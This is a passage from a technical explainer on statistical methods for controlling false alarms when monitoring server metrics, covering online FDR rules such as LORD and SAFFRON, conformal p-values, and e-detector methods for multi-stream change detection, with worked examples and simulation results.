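A hospital regulator can wait for the quarter's data and compare the p-values of all its charts before deciding which ones to act on, but an alerting system has to decide on each reading as it arrives, and the readings never stop. BH doesn't work under those conditions, because its cutoff depends on p-values that don't exist yet. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that rerunning such a procedure whenever new tests come in can reverse earlier decisions. This is a problem for alerting, because an operator can't take back a page that has already gone out.

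Since 2008, statisticians have developed rules that control the false discovery rate while tests keep arriving. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) adapted these rules to monitoring. Three of its four authors worked at Amazon Research. The rules draw the error probability for each test from a limited supply, and each alert adds some back.

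### Spending and earning error probability

Testing every reading at the same level, or false-alarm probability, does not control the FDR, because a healthy stream that runs long enough will almost certainly raise a false alarm. Alpha-spending is a much stricter policy that extends the Bonferroni correction to an unlimited number of tests. The operator chooses levels that shrink fast enough to add up to, say, 0.05 over all time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the levels must approach zero to keep their total finite, and the chance of detecting a fault then approaches zero too.

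In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a solution called alpha-investing. The operator starts with a small budget and picks a significance level α for each test. If the test raises an alert, the budget rises by a fixed reward; otherwise, it falls by α/(1 − α). The operator can keep testing at useful levels indefinitely as long as alerts keep coming.

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, explain why the reward is safe. The expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the levels used so far. Keeping that sum below *q* times the number of alerts is enough to hold the FDR at a target *q*, so each new alert lets the operator add another *q* to the sum. The argument requires independent p-values and a rule under which an extra alert never lowers a later level. Foster and Stine's original rule lacks that property.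 According to *SAFFRON* (2018), it provably controls only the modified FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alerts.

### LORD and a run of ten tests

LORD, a rule by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, does have the property. It sets each level according to how long ago the earlier alerts occurred. In the improved version by Ramdas and colleagues, the level for test *t* is

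αₜ = *w*₀γ(*t*) + (*q* − *w*₀)γ(*t* − τ₁) + *q*[γ(*t* − τ₂) + γ(*t* − τ₃) + …]

Here *w*₀ is the starting budget, usually half of *q*, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of past alerts. The function γ spreads the starting budget and the reward from each alert over all future tests. Its values fall steadily and add up to no more than one. The usual choice is γ(*j*) = 0.0722 log(max(*j*, 2)) / (*j*e^√(log *j*)), which starts at 0.050, 0.011 and 0.009. The reward for the first alert is only *q* − *w*₀ because the FDR calculation divides by one whether there have been no alerts or one, and the divisor starts to grow only with the second alert.

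The table applies LORD to ten invented p-values with *q* at 10% and a starting budget of 0.05.

| Test | p-value | Level | Result | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.0025 | – | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | alert | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | alert | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.0059 | – | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | – | 0.186 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.0016 | – | 0.185 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | alert | 0.283 |
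| 8 | 0.35 | 0.0062 | – | 0.277 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.0021 | – | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.0018 | – | 0.273 |

The significance level jumps after each alert and then drops quickly. The p-value of 0.0040 in test 5 triggers no alert, although it would have in test 4 or test 8. BH, applied to all ten p-values at once with the same 10% target, would raise four alerts instead of three, including one for test 5. LORD is stricter because it reserves error probability for future tests. After ten tests it has used only 0.027, and with three alerts the total could go as high as 0.3.

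SAFFRON is designed to waste less of the budget than LORD. LORD counts every test against the budget as if the stream were healthy, although a test that finds a real fault can't produce a false alarm. SAFFRON counts only tests with p-values above a cutoff, usually one half, and counts those double. Half of all healthy tests have p-values above one half, so a healthy test uses the same amount of the budget on average, while most real faults use none. In the run above, only tests 6, 9 and 10 would count. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) finds that SAFFRON can beat LORD when a substantial share of the tests involve real effects and those effects are strong. Rebjock and colleagues say this share typically has to be more than 50%. They expect anomalies in less than 1% of readings in monitoring, so SAFFRON offers no advantage there.

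### Quiet months and long outages

Rare anomalies cause a more serious problem, which Ramdas and colleagues call alpha-death. Without alerts there are no rewards, so the level keeps falling. The table shows LORD's level, with the same settings as before, on a stream that has one reading a minute and has had no alerts. The last column gives the chance of catching a fault that shifts one normally distributed reading by four standard deviations.

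| Time since the start | Level | Equivalent limits (standard deviations) | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.0025 | 3.0 | 84% |
| One day | 1.2 in a million | 4.9 | 20% |
| One week | 1.6 in 10 million | 5.2 | 11% |
| One year | 2.4 in a billion | 6.0 | 2% |

A server that has run without trouble for a year is thus almost unmonitored, at least for faults of this size. Ramdas and colleagues regard this as reasonable for a fixed batch of tests, where the analysis ends once the budget is spent, but a company's server monitoring has no end point.

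The opposite problem follows a long outage. A stream with one reading a minute can raise 60 alerts in an hour, and LORD rewards each of them separately, although the engineers are dealing with one incident. Right after the 60th alert, the significance level is about 0.017, equivalent to limits at 2.4 standard deviations, and a false alarm is about six times as likely as with limits at three. A 10% target also allows six false alerts alongside 60 true ones, and all six can come in the quiet hours after the outage, when every alert is false, without breaking the guarantee. Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking, and in their simulations it led to bursts of false discoveries when a period with few real effects followed one with many.

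### Forgetting old tests

Both problems arise because LORD gives every alert since the start equal weight. Ramdas and colleagues suggested a discount factor δ slightly below one, so that an alert from *k* tests ago counts as δ^*k* of an alert. The rule then controls the expected ratio of discounted false alerts to all discounted alerts. With δ at 0.99, an alert from 100 readings ago has 37% of its original weight. This largely prevents piggybacking, because old rewards fade.

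It does not prevent alpha-death, since the levels now fall even faster after an alert. Ramdas and colleagues proposed to stop testing when the budget runs low, wait for the weight of past results to decay, and start again. Rebjock and colleagues object that the operator would miss even the most extreme readings during the pause, and that nobody has proved the FDR stays under control after the restart.

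Their own solution is a minimum level. If nothing has happened for a long time, the discounted count of false alarms has faded as well, which leaves room for a small, constant amount of spending. Their version of LORD is

αₜ = *q*η max(γ(*t*), 1 − δ) + *q*[δ^(*t* − τ₁)γ(*t* − τ₁) + δ^(*t* − τ₂)γ(*t* − τ₂) + …]

The constant η is a smoothing term added to the number of alerts before dividing by the sum. The level never falls below *q*η(1 − δ), however long the stream has been quiet. With *q* at 10%, η at 1 and δ at 0.99, the minimum is 0.001, equivalent to limits at about 3.3 standard deviations. With this minimum, the four-standard-deviation fault has a 76% chance of being detected after a quiet year, compared with 2% under ordinary LORD.

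The minimum level also sets a minimum rate of false alarms. At 0.001, a healthy stream with one reading a minute averages at least 1.4 false alarms a day, and 10,000 such streams average more than 14,000. If one reading in 10,000 is anomalous, the operator gets about ten false alarms for each anomaly, so at least 90% of alerts are false despite the 10% target. The proof still holds because the discounted FDR covers only about the last 100 readings, and most stretches of that length contain no alerts and so count as zero. But this guarantee is much weaker than a 10% limit on the share of all alerts that are false.

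A longer memory lowers the minimum. With the same *q* and η, the earlier budget of one false page a week across 10,000 streams (about 1 in 100 million per test) requires a memory of 10 million readings, or 19 years of data from a single stream.

### When one reading depends on the last

The argument for LORD also assumes independent p-values, but a slow server is usually still slow a minute later, so successive p-values are often dependent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that both rules still control the FDR when the dependence is positive and limited to nearby tests. For arbitrary dependence, a correction like the one for BH divides the level at test *t* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*. That sum grows without limit, so it pushes the levels toward zero on an endless stream.

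Rebjock and colleagues assume instead that each p-value depends only on the previous *L*. This is plausible if the p-values come from a forecast that uses a fixed number of recent readings and accounts for the pattern in the data. They then delay the reward for each alert by *L* readings, so that it arrives after any random fluctuation behind the alert has passed. Otherwise, a false alarm would immediately loosen the limit for the next few readings, which share the same fluctuation. The proof covers only a discounted version of the modified FDR.

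### Simulations and server data

In their main simulation, Rebjock and colleagues compared forgetting versions of LORD and SAFFRON with the originals and with ADDIS, a refinement of SAFFRON. They varied the share of anomalies from 0.01% to 90% and generated 100 series of 20,000 readings for each share. Normal readings came from a bell curve and anomalies from a wider one with the same centre, which made many anomalies look normal. The target was 10% and δ was 0.99.

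As anomalies became rarer, the older rules soon detected almost none of them, and their precision stayed high only because they raised so few alerts. The forgetting rules still found a substantial share of the anomalies and kept the discounted FDR under control, but their ordinary precision fell, as the arithmetic above suggests.

The researchers also compared their rules with a fixed cutoff on the p-value and found a similar trade-off between precision and the share of anomalies detected. Rebjock and colleagues see the advantage of their rules as letting an operator choose an error target beforehand, without labelled examples of real faults, and do not claim better accuracy. That matters to an operator with thousands of unlabelled metrics. When anomalies are rare, however, the target applies to the discounted FDR, not to the precision that the on-call engineer experiences.

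They tested LORD and SAFFRON, each with and without forgetting, on real data from the Server Machine Dataset, a public collection of server metrics in which 4.16% of time points are labeled anomalous. They calculated each p-value from a bell curve fitted to the preceding readings. None of the four rules kept the ordinary FDR very close to its target, although they did much better on the discounted FDR. At low targets, the versions with forgetting detected more anomalies.

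The way the researchers combined metrics may explain some of the mismatch. The labels apply to a whole machine, so they gave each time point the smallest p-value among all the machine's metrics. With 30 independent healthy metrics, the smallest p-value is below 0.01 about 26% of the time instead of 1%. No rule that works through time can correct for this ordinary multiple-comparisons problem afterwards. Rebjock and colleagues also note that public datasets contain unrealistically many anomalies and that forgetting would not help in such data, so their evidence for very rare anomalies comes only from simulations.

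### How much clean history a p-value needs

All these rules need p-values that are accurate even when they are very small. The counting method from the first section, which ranks a new reading among *n* known-normal ones, provides them without assuming a bell curve. Statisticians call the results conformal p-values and the *n* readings the calibration set. The smallest possible value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a p-value of 1 in 100,000 requires about 69 days of known-normal readings at one a minute.

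This makes alpha-death worse. If an operator collects those 69 days of clean readings, starts LORD with the settings used above, and gets no alert in the first 190 or so readings (a little over three hours), LORD's level falls below 1 in 100,000. After that, no reading can raise an alert, however extreme, unless the calibration set grows enormously. The forgetting version's minimum level of 0.001 needs only 999 clean readings, which is a strong practical argument for it.

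Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the operator can rank readings by scores from any anomaly-detection model instead of by their raw values, provided that the model is trained on different data from the calibration set. A poor model makes the p-values less informative but not invalid. If clean data are scarce, the operator can use the same readings for training and calibration by repeatedly leaving some out, but the guarantee is then weaker. Fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores allows arbitrarily small p-values but removes the guarantee for finite samples.

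The method's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that a healthy new reading is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration readings. Time series can violate this assumption. For example, normal noon traffic will rank near the top of a calibration set collected at night. Removing daily and weekly patterns first helps, as does giving more weight to calibration readings from similar conditions, though exact guarantees then depend on choosing the right weights.

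Even with exchangeable readings, the stated false-alarm probability is an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. Suppose each of 10,000 streams has its own 999 calibration readings and raises an alert whenever a reading is more extreme than all of them. The average false-alarm probability is 0.001, as intended. But about 1,350 of the streams have, by chance, calibration sets without any very extreme readings. Their false-alarm probability is more than double the average, and they produce about 40% of the false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes a correction that makes the guarantee hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. In its tests on credit card fraud and other data, the correction achieved this but detected somewhat fewer outliers.

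### BH on a sliding window

In *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023) consider alpha-investing too weak for conformal p-values and instead apply BH to a sliding window of the latest *m* readings. They find that this works only if the calibration set is the right size.

One simulation repeatedly tested 100 readings containing a single anomaly, using calibration sets of different sizes. As the calibration set grew, the false discovery rate rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern and met the target only at particular sizes. For a target *q* and a window of *m* readings, those sizes are one less than a multiple of *m*/*q*. The smallest is 999 for a window of 100 and a target of 10%. At that target, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for a lone alert among 100 tests is 0.001. According to the paper's formula, the probability that a healthy reading has a p-value at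 or below this limit is 0.001 with 999 calibration readings and almost 0.002 with 1,000.

The sawtooth comes from the paper's definition of the p-value, which can be zero because it omits the 1 that the usual conformal formula adds. With the usual formula, a badly chosen calibration set size causes missed detections instead. For example, with 998 calibration readings the smallest possible p-value is 1/999, just above 0.001, so a lone anomaly can never raise an alert.

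Krönert and colleagues also showed that controlling the false share within each window does not control it over the whole series. They split a series of 1,000 readings into ten windows and applied BH at 10% to each. The false share averaged about 10% within the windows but more than 20% over the full series. A window without alerts has a false share of zero, which lowers the average over windows. The same window adds nothing to the full-series calculation, where false alarms from other quiet windows still count in full.

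The same thing happens across a fleet. Suppose an operator runs LORD separately on 10,000 streams with a starting budget of 0.05 each. The 9,990 healthy streams may eventually produce up to 500 false alarms. If the ten faulty streams raise ten true alerts each, more than 80% of the fleet's alerts could be false, even though every stream meets its 10% target.

For a single series, Krönert and colleagues solve the problem by controlling the modified FDR in each window, which requires running BH at a stricter target. If a share π of readings is anomalous, that target is approximately *q*/(1 + (1 − *q*)/(*m*π)). With windows of *m* = 100 readings and an overall target *q* of 10%, BH has to run at 5.3% if 1% of readings are anomalous, and at 1% if 0.1% are. The calibration set needs 1,899 readings in the first case, 9,999 in the second, and 90,999 if only one reading in 10,000 is anomalous. Their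 proofs assume that readings are independent and that anomalies occur independently.

An operator who knows π doesn't need windows. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) points out that a fixed cutoff of π*q*/(1 + π − *q*) also controls the FDR. With 0.1% anomalies and a 10% target, the cutoff is 0.00011. For 10,000 readings, that means about 1.1 false alarms and ten anomalies, so about 10% of alerts are false if the cutoff catches all ten. The same base-rate arithmetic justified the hospital regulator's fixed cutoff, and it fails in the same way if anomalies become rarer.

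### Snap's engagement metrics

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Online FDR Controlled Anomaly Detection for Streaming Time Series*, took a different approach to the metrics of Snap, the company behind Snapchat. These metrics measure how people use the app, such as how many are active and how long they stay. The researchers split each series into a trend, a repeating weekly pattern and a remainder, then looked for anomalies in the remainder.

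They estimate the probability that a reading is normal given its value, called the local false discovery rate, instead of using a p-value. It equals (1 − π)*f*₀(*x*)/*f*(*x*), where *f*₀ is the density of normal readings and *f* that of all readings. The method is empirical Bayes because it estimates π and both densities from the data. An alert goes out if the average local rate over all alerts so far, including the new one, is at or below the target.

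Suppose the target is 10% and two earlier alerts had local rates of 2% and 5%. A new reading with a local rate of 20% raises an alert because it brings the average to 9%. If the next reading has a local rate of 15%, it raises no alert because the average would be 10.5%. The method avoids alpha-death because a reading with a local rate below the target always raises an alert. But it is very prone to piggybacking. After ten alerts with local rates of 1%, it raises an alert even if the next reading is certainly normal, because the average stays within 10%.

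Wang and colleagues report that, on Snap's own data, their method flagged an anomaly during a football match in Paris in February 2018 and spikes during a student walkout that March. A method from Twitter missed the spikes. They also added artificial anomalies to 4,458 readings with Snap's real trend and weekly pattern. The false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target at every check, even when the noise was correlated over time, and their method missed fewer anomalies than Twitter's. But between 1% and 5% of these readings were anomalous. If anomalies were rarer, there would be far fewer extreme readings to estimate *f* from, and the local rates would be less reliable.

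### Newer methods and use in practice

Hennhöfer and colleagues' 2026 Python package, nonconform, provides conformal p-values and BH. In a batch demonstration on a public dataset, with 1,000 calibration readings and a 20% target for false discoveries, 18% of the alerts were false and the software detected 99% of the anomalies. The researchers note that online rules are more conservative in practice because they can't use later p-values. For streams, the package can also combine successive p-values into a running measure of evidence that the data have changed.

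Statisticians are still extending the online rules. *e-GAI* (2025) reworks alpha-investing to use e-values, an alternative to p-values that suits evidence accumulated over time. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adds feedback to the testing rule, which could suit on-call teams because they usually find out within hours whether a page was justified. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) deals with streams that form a hierarchy, as the metrics of servers, services and data centres do.

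There is little evidence that anyone uses these rules to page engineers. Rebjock and colleagues report no deployment at Amazon. They deliberately did not cover pairing their rules with real detection models, and they did not study how to choose δ, though they expect the choice to affect performance noticeably. Krönert and colleagues support their method with proofs and simulations. Wang and colleagues designed theirs for real-time use at Snap and ran it on company data, but they do not say whether it went into continuous operation. The review by Robertson and colleagues draws its examples from website experiments, clinical trials and shared research databases. In those fields a test may take weeks and real effects are fairly common, so the budget lasts much longer than it does on a server that reports every minute and rarely fails.

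## Detecting which of many streams has changed

The rules from Amazon's researchers test each reading separately, but many faults persist, and a CUSUM can detect these sooner by adding up evidence across readings. When there are many streams, each may change at its own time or not at all. The operator then also has to decide which streams to report as changed, and some of the reported streams will be healthy.

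Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) work out how to limit false alarms when monitoring many streams. Their paper, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, starts from a conflict between the average run length and the false discovery rate (FDR). They first released it in 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

### A report that is always false

People who design change detectors aim for an average run length that is long but finite, such as 10,000 readings. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a detector with a finite average run length cannot keep the FDR below 100% for every way of choosing when to report. The proof takes only a few steps:

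1. Suppose that no stream ever changes and that the average run length is finite.
2. An alarm is then certain to come eventually. If there were any chance of waiting forever, the average wait would be infinite.
3. Suppose the operator reports as soon as the first alarm comes.
4. No stream has changed, so every stream in the report is a false alarm.
5. The false share is 100% every time, so its average, the FDR, is also 100%.

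Increasing the average run length doesn't lower the FDR on a healthy system. A detector that averages ten million readings before its first false alarm still raises one eventually, and everything it reports is false. Halme and Koivunen note that if a rule keeps the FDR at or below 5% with no time limit, whatever the streams do, it must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on a healthy system, so its average run length is infinite.

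The proof doesn't contradict the many methods that control the FDR at fixed times. Suppose a method has an FDR of 5% at noon. On a healthy system, it flags nothing at noon on at least 95% of days, and each of those days counts as zero in the average share of flags that are false. An operator who reports at the first alarm leaves out the times with no flags, which kept that average low. A regulator who checks charts on the last day of each quarter can rely on a fixed-time guarantee because the date doesn't depend on the data, but an on-call engineer can't, because an alarm triggers the page.

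*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) gives a fixed-time method. It runs a CUSUM on each stream, converts the totals into p-values, much as the English hospital regulator did, and reapplies BH to them at every time step. If the streams are independent, the FDR at any fixed time does not exceed the target.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated this method on 100 healthy streams for 400 steps, with a target FDR of 5%. The FDR was 5.1% at step 100, 5.4% at step 200 and 4.7% at step 400, which is consistent with the guarantee. But the method raised a false alarm at some point in about 91% of the runs, so a user who reported at the first alarm would have had an FDR of about 91%.

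### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas resolve the conflict by allowing more error the longer the operator expects to monitor. They define

error over patience = the largest possible value of (error in the report) / (expected time until the report)

The error can be the FDR, the family-wise error rate or the expected number of false alarms. "Largest possible" covers every combination of change times and every rule for deciding when to report with a finite expected wait. The rule can use data from all the streams. For example, the operator may report at the first alarm, at the fifth, or at the end of a shift.

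If error over patience is at most α, a report with an expected wait of *B* steps has an error of at most α*B*. An operator who can accept an error of *q* over *B* steps therefore sets α = *q*/*B*. For an error of 5% over 400 steps, α is 0.05/400 = 0.000125. The FDR is then at most 5% for any report by step 400, including one at the first alarm. If no alarm has come by step 400, the operator reports nothing, and the false share counts as zero.

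This limit also implies a minimum average run length. On a healthy system, the FDR at the first alarm is 1, so the expected wait must be at least 1/α, or 8,000 steps for all the streams together. The limit also applies when some streams have changed. Suppose the operator waits until the rule flags five streams at once, and at most two streams ever change. Then at least three of the five flags, or 60%, are false, so the expected wait must be at least 0.6 × 8,000 = 4,800 steps.

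The guarantee weakens as time passes. At the same α, the permitted FDR is 50% for an expected wait of 4,000 steps, and there is no limit after 8,000 steps. The operator has to choose a time horizon in advance, and a longer one requires a smaller α.

### Evidence that can start at any time

The rule that meets this limit uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when nothing has changed. A large e-value is therefore unlikely to come from chance alone. For example, the probability that it reaches 100 on an unchanged stream is at most 1%, because otherwise its expected value would be more than one.

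A CUSUM adds up the logarithm of the ratio *L* = *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), where *f*₀ is the density before a change and *f*₁ is the density after it. The ratio *L* is an e-value because it is never negative and its mean is one on a stream that has not changed. To compute that mean, we multiply *f*₁/*f*₀ by *f*₀ and integrate, which gives the integral of *f*₁, and that is one.

An operator can accumulate evidence by multiplying the ratios from successive readings. The running product is an e-process: for a healthy stream, its expected value is at most one whenever the operator chooses to stop. But a single product that starts with the first reading is nearly useless for detecting late changes. If the operator is looking for a rise of two standard deviations, each healthy reading lowers the logarithm of the product by two on average. After 1,000 healthy readings, it would take about 1,000 faulty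 ones to bring the product back to one.

The Shiryaev-Roberts method avoids this by starting a new product at every reading and adding them all up. It needs only one stored number per stream, updated by the recursion

*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1)*L*ₜ, starting from *M*₀ = 0

The table applies it to the five readings from the CUSUM example in the first section.

| Minute | Reading | Ratio *L* | Shiryaev-Roberts value *M* |
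|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 16 | 118 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 720 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 25 | 17,700 |

A CUSUM uses the largest of the products instead of their sum. Its total of 9.4 after the fifth reading corresponds to a product of about 12,100, so most of the Shiryaev-Roberts value comes from one starting point.

On a healthy stream, each step adds one to *M* and then multiplies the result by a factor that averages one. The expected value of *M* therefore rises by one per step and is 400 after 400 steps. If the operator stops at a time that depends on the data, the expected value of *M* is still at most the expected time monitored. A running measure with this property is called an e-detector. If the operator raises an alarm when *M* reaches 8,000, *M* averages at least 8,000 at the alarm, so the average time until a false alarm is at least 8,000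 steps.

### A threshold that falls as more streams look abnormal

Suppose an operator runs an e-detector on each of *K* streams. At every step, the rule of Dandapanthula and Ramdas ranks the streams by their *M* values, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th highest value is at least *K*/(α*r*), and declares that the top *r* streams have changed. This rule, which they call e-d-BH, applies the BH idea to e-detectors. A stricter version, e-d-Bonferroni, declares a change only in streams whose *M* value is at least *K*/α.

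With 100 streams and α set to 0.05/400, the threshold is 800,000 for a single stream but only 80,000 each for ten streams. The table shows the five highest of 100 invented values.

| Rank *r* | Value of *M* | Threshold, 800,000/*r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 410,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 290,000 | 267,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 90,000 | 160,000 |

The BH-type rule flags the top three streams as changed, because the third-ranked value is above its threshold and no lower-ranked value is above its own. The Bonferroni-type rule flags none.

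The proof that this limits error over patience is short. Suppose the rule has declared *N* streams at the time of the report, and *V* of them are healthy. Every declared stream has a value of at least *K*/(α*N*), which rearranges to 1/*N* ≤ α*M*/*K*. The false share *V*/*N* is 1/*N* added up once for each healthy stream in the report. Hence

*V*/*N* ≤ (α/*K*) × (sum of *M* over all healthy streams)

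The expected value of *M* on each healthy stream is at most the expected time until the report, and there are at most *K* such streams. The expected value of the right-hand side is therefore at most α times the expected time. The expected value of the left-hand side is the FDR, so dividing by the expected time gives an error over patience of at most α.

The proof holds even when the streams are dependent, because it only adds up averages, and correlation doesn't change their sum. E-detectors therefore don't need a correction like the one BH requires under arbitrary dependence.

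However, each e-detector must remain valid for someone who can see all the streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an artificial example in which one stream always shows the next reading of another. In a data centre, a load balancer might record a burst of requests a minute before the server behind it gets busy. An operator who reports a minute after each such burst will do so just when the evidence from the server is high by chance. The expected value of *M* can then exceed the time monitored, even if the detector would be valid for someone watching only the server. Correlation between readings taken at the same moment doesn't cause this problem.

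### Simulations with 100 streams

In their main test of how fast the rules find changes, Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed readings. Either 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. Monitoring ended at step 400, the error budget was 5%, and every rule used Shiryaev-Roberts values. They also ran 4,000 simulations in which nothing changed. The last two columns give the average number of steps from the change until a rule had flagged 80% of the changed streams at once.

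| Rule | Threshold | No-change runs with a false alarm | Delay, 10 changed streams | Delay, 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, uncorrected | 8,000 | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| BH-type rule | 800,000/*r* | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Bonferroni-type rule | 800,000 | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |

The separate charts were adjusted for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams. A 97% chance of at least one false alarm across 100 independent charts means that each chart had about a 3.4% chance of a false alarm, which is below its 5% limit.

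The BH-type rule almost eliminated this problem but took nine extra steps when 50 streams had changed and 23 when ten had. It is faster when many streams change together because its threshold falls to 20,000 once it has flagged 40 of them. The Bonferroni-type rule needed 35 more steps than the BH-type rule to find 40 of the 50, but it limits the expected number of false alarms, not just their share of all alarms.

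The rules find the changed streams gradually. In a similar set of runs with 50 changed streams, the first report from the BH-type rule came about 29 steps after the change and contained only two of them on average. An engineer who assumed the first report was complete would greatly underestimate how many streams had changed. For someone who only needs to know that something has changed, a detector that raises one alarm for the whole set is often faster.

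These conditions were favourable because the rules were given the distribution of healthy readings and the exact size of the shift. All the paper's experiments use simulated data.

### What more streams cost

The delays in the table are easy to approximate. As with a CUSUM, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the evidence that each reading adds on average, which is μ²/2 for a shift of μ standard deviations:

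delay ≈ log(*K*/(α*r*)) / (μ²/2)

For a shift of half a standard deviation, this is eight times the logarithm of the threshold. With 40 streams flagged, it gives 79 steps for the BH-type rule, compared with 76.9 in the simulation. For the Bonferroni-type rule, where the threshold is always *K*/α, it gives 109 steps, compared with 112.0.

The delay grows slowly with the number of streams *K* because *K* is inside the logarithm. If the number of changed streams stays the same, going from 100 streams to 10,000 adds about 37 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation but only about 2.3 for a shift of two standard deviations.

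Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove a bound that holds without approximation. Suppose that *m* streams change at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the BH-type rule will have flagged at least *r* of them once the number of readings since the change reaches

(4/μ²) log(*K*/(α*r*)) + (8/μ²) log(*m*/(δ(*m* − *r* + 1)))

The total number of streams again appears only inside a logarithm. However, the bound is conservative. For a 90% chance of finding 40 of the 50 changed streams in the simulation, it requires 281 readings, almost four times the average delay.

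For independent, normally distributed streams, the researchers also show that when α is very small, the shortest possible worst-case delay for any rule with the same limit on error over patience is about 2 log(1/α)/μ², which both of their rules achieve. This result does not establish which of the two is faster at practical error levels, where their delays differed greatly in the simulations.

If the number of changed streams grows in proportion to the total, *K*/*r* stays constant and extra streams add no delay. Chen, Zhang and Poor (2020) proved a similar result for a different rule in *A False Discovery Rate Oriented Approach to Parallel Sequential Change Detection Problems*, assuming that each stream has the same chance of changing at some point. Under FDR control, the average delay stays bounded however many streams there are, while under family-wise control it grows with the logarithm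 of their number. If a company adds healthy servers while the number of faults stays the same, the delay will still grow logarithmically.

For the fleet of 10,000 streams with one reading a minute, limiting the BH-type rule to at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a healthy week sets the threshold for a single stream at about two billion. A shift of two standard deviations then takes about 11 readings to detect. The separate CUSUMs in the first section took about nine, so they were about two minutes faster, but their limit was much looser, at one false page a week on average.

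### When the distribution is unknown

The ratio *L* requires both densities, but few operators know how a fault will change their readings. An e-detector can instead use any non-negative factor that averages at most one on a healthy stream, given everything seen so far. In one experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used a factor of 1.5 for a reading above the normal centre and 0.5 for a reading below it. This factor averages one if healthy readings are equally likely to fall on either side.

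This factor doesn't depend on how extreme a reading is, so it isn't vulnerable to the frequent extremes that made the 5.7-standard-deviation limits in the first section unreliable. The researchers tested it on 100 streams with very heavy tails, 20 of which changed. The FDR stayed well below 5%, whether the streams were independent or had a correlation of 0.5. However, the factor is slow to detect changes. Even if every reading is above the centre, a stream that starts from zero needs 31 readings to reach 800,000.

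The factor also depends on the operator describing normal readings correctly. Suppose growing traffic puts 70% of healthy readings above the old centre. The average factor is then 1.2 instead of one, and the logarithm of the evidence rises by about 0.08 per reading. Even without a fault, the stream's evidence will reach 800,000 after roughly 180 readings. Correcting for the number of streams cannot prevent this, just as it could not make up for overdispersion in the hospital data.

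A metric that depends on its own past needs a factor that accounts for this. In another experiment, the expected value of each healthy count depended on the previous count, and the researchers used the exact model to calculate the factors. An operator would have to estimate such a model. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how much longer detection takes when the distribution after the change has to be estimated as well.

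### Fixed times and changing sets of sensors

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025; journal version 2026) covers networks in which the set of active sensors changes over time, as the set of servers in a fleet does. The paper's method controls the FDR at each fixed time.

For a fixed set of streams, the basic version divides each stream's Shiryaev-Roberts value, *M*, by the elapsed time, *t*. The expected value of *M* on a healthy stream is at most *t*, so the ratio is an e-value. The rule then declares that the top *r* streams have changed if each has an *M* of at least *Kt*/(*qr*), where *K* is the number of streams and *q* is the target FDR.

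In the simulations above, that threshold is 2,000*t*/*r*, which is lower than the BH-type rule's 800,000/*r* until the two become equal at step 400. The fixed-time rule was therefore faster, finding 40 of 50 changed streams in 68.3 steps, almost as quickly as the uncorrected charts. It raised a false alarm at some point in 5.9% of the no-change runs, just above the 5% target, although the guarantee doesn't cover reports at the first alarm. Methods with a fixed-time guarantee can thus behave very differently at the first alarm, from 5.9% here to 91% for Gandy and Lau's method.

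The threshold rises as long as monitoring continues. Halme and Koivunen warn that rising thresholds can cause long delays in detecting changes that occur late, but with this rule the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of time. Each tenfold increase in elapsed time adds about 18 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation and about one step for a shift of two standard deviations.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a method that keeps the FDR below a fixed target whenever the operator reports, with no time limit. It uses e-processes that give each possible starting time *j* a weight of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). The weights sum to one, so the expected value of each e-process stays at or below one on a healthy stream. This method cannot have a finite average run length, because a rule with a 5% target has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm if nothing changes.

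Late changes have very small weights, so they take longer to detect. For a change at step 101, the lower weight adds about 74 steps of delay if the shift is half a standard deviation. The added delay is much smaller for large shifts. On the fleet of 10,000 streams, a shift of two standard deviations after a full year would take about 19 readings to detect with a 5% target, compared with 11 under the weekly budget. An operator who mainly worries about large, lasting faults might accept eight more minutes of delay in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't expire.

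### Using knowledge of how often streams change

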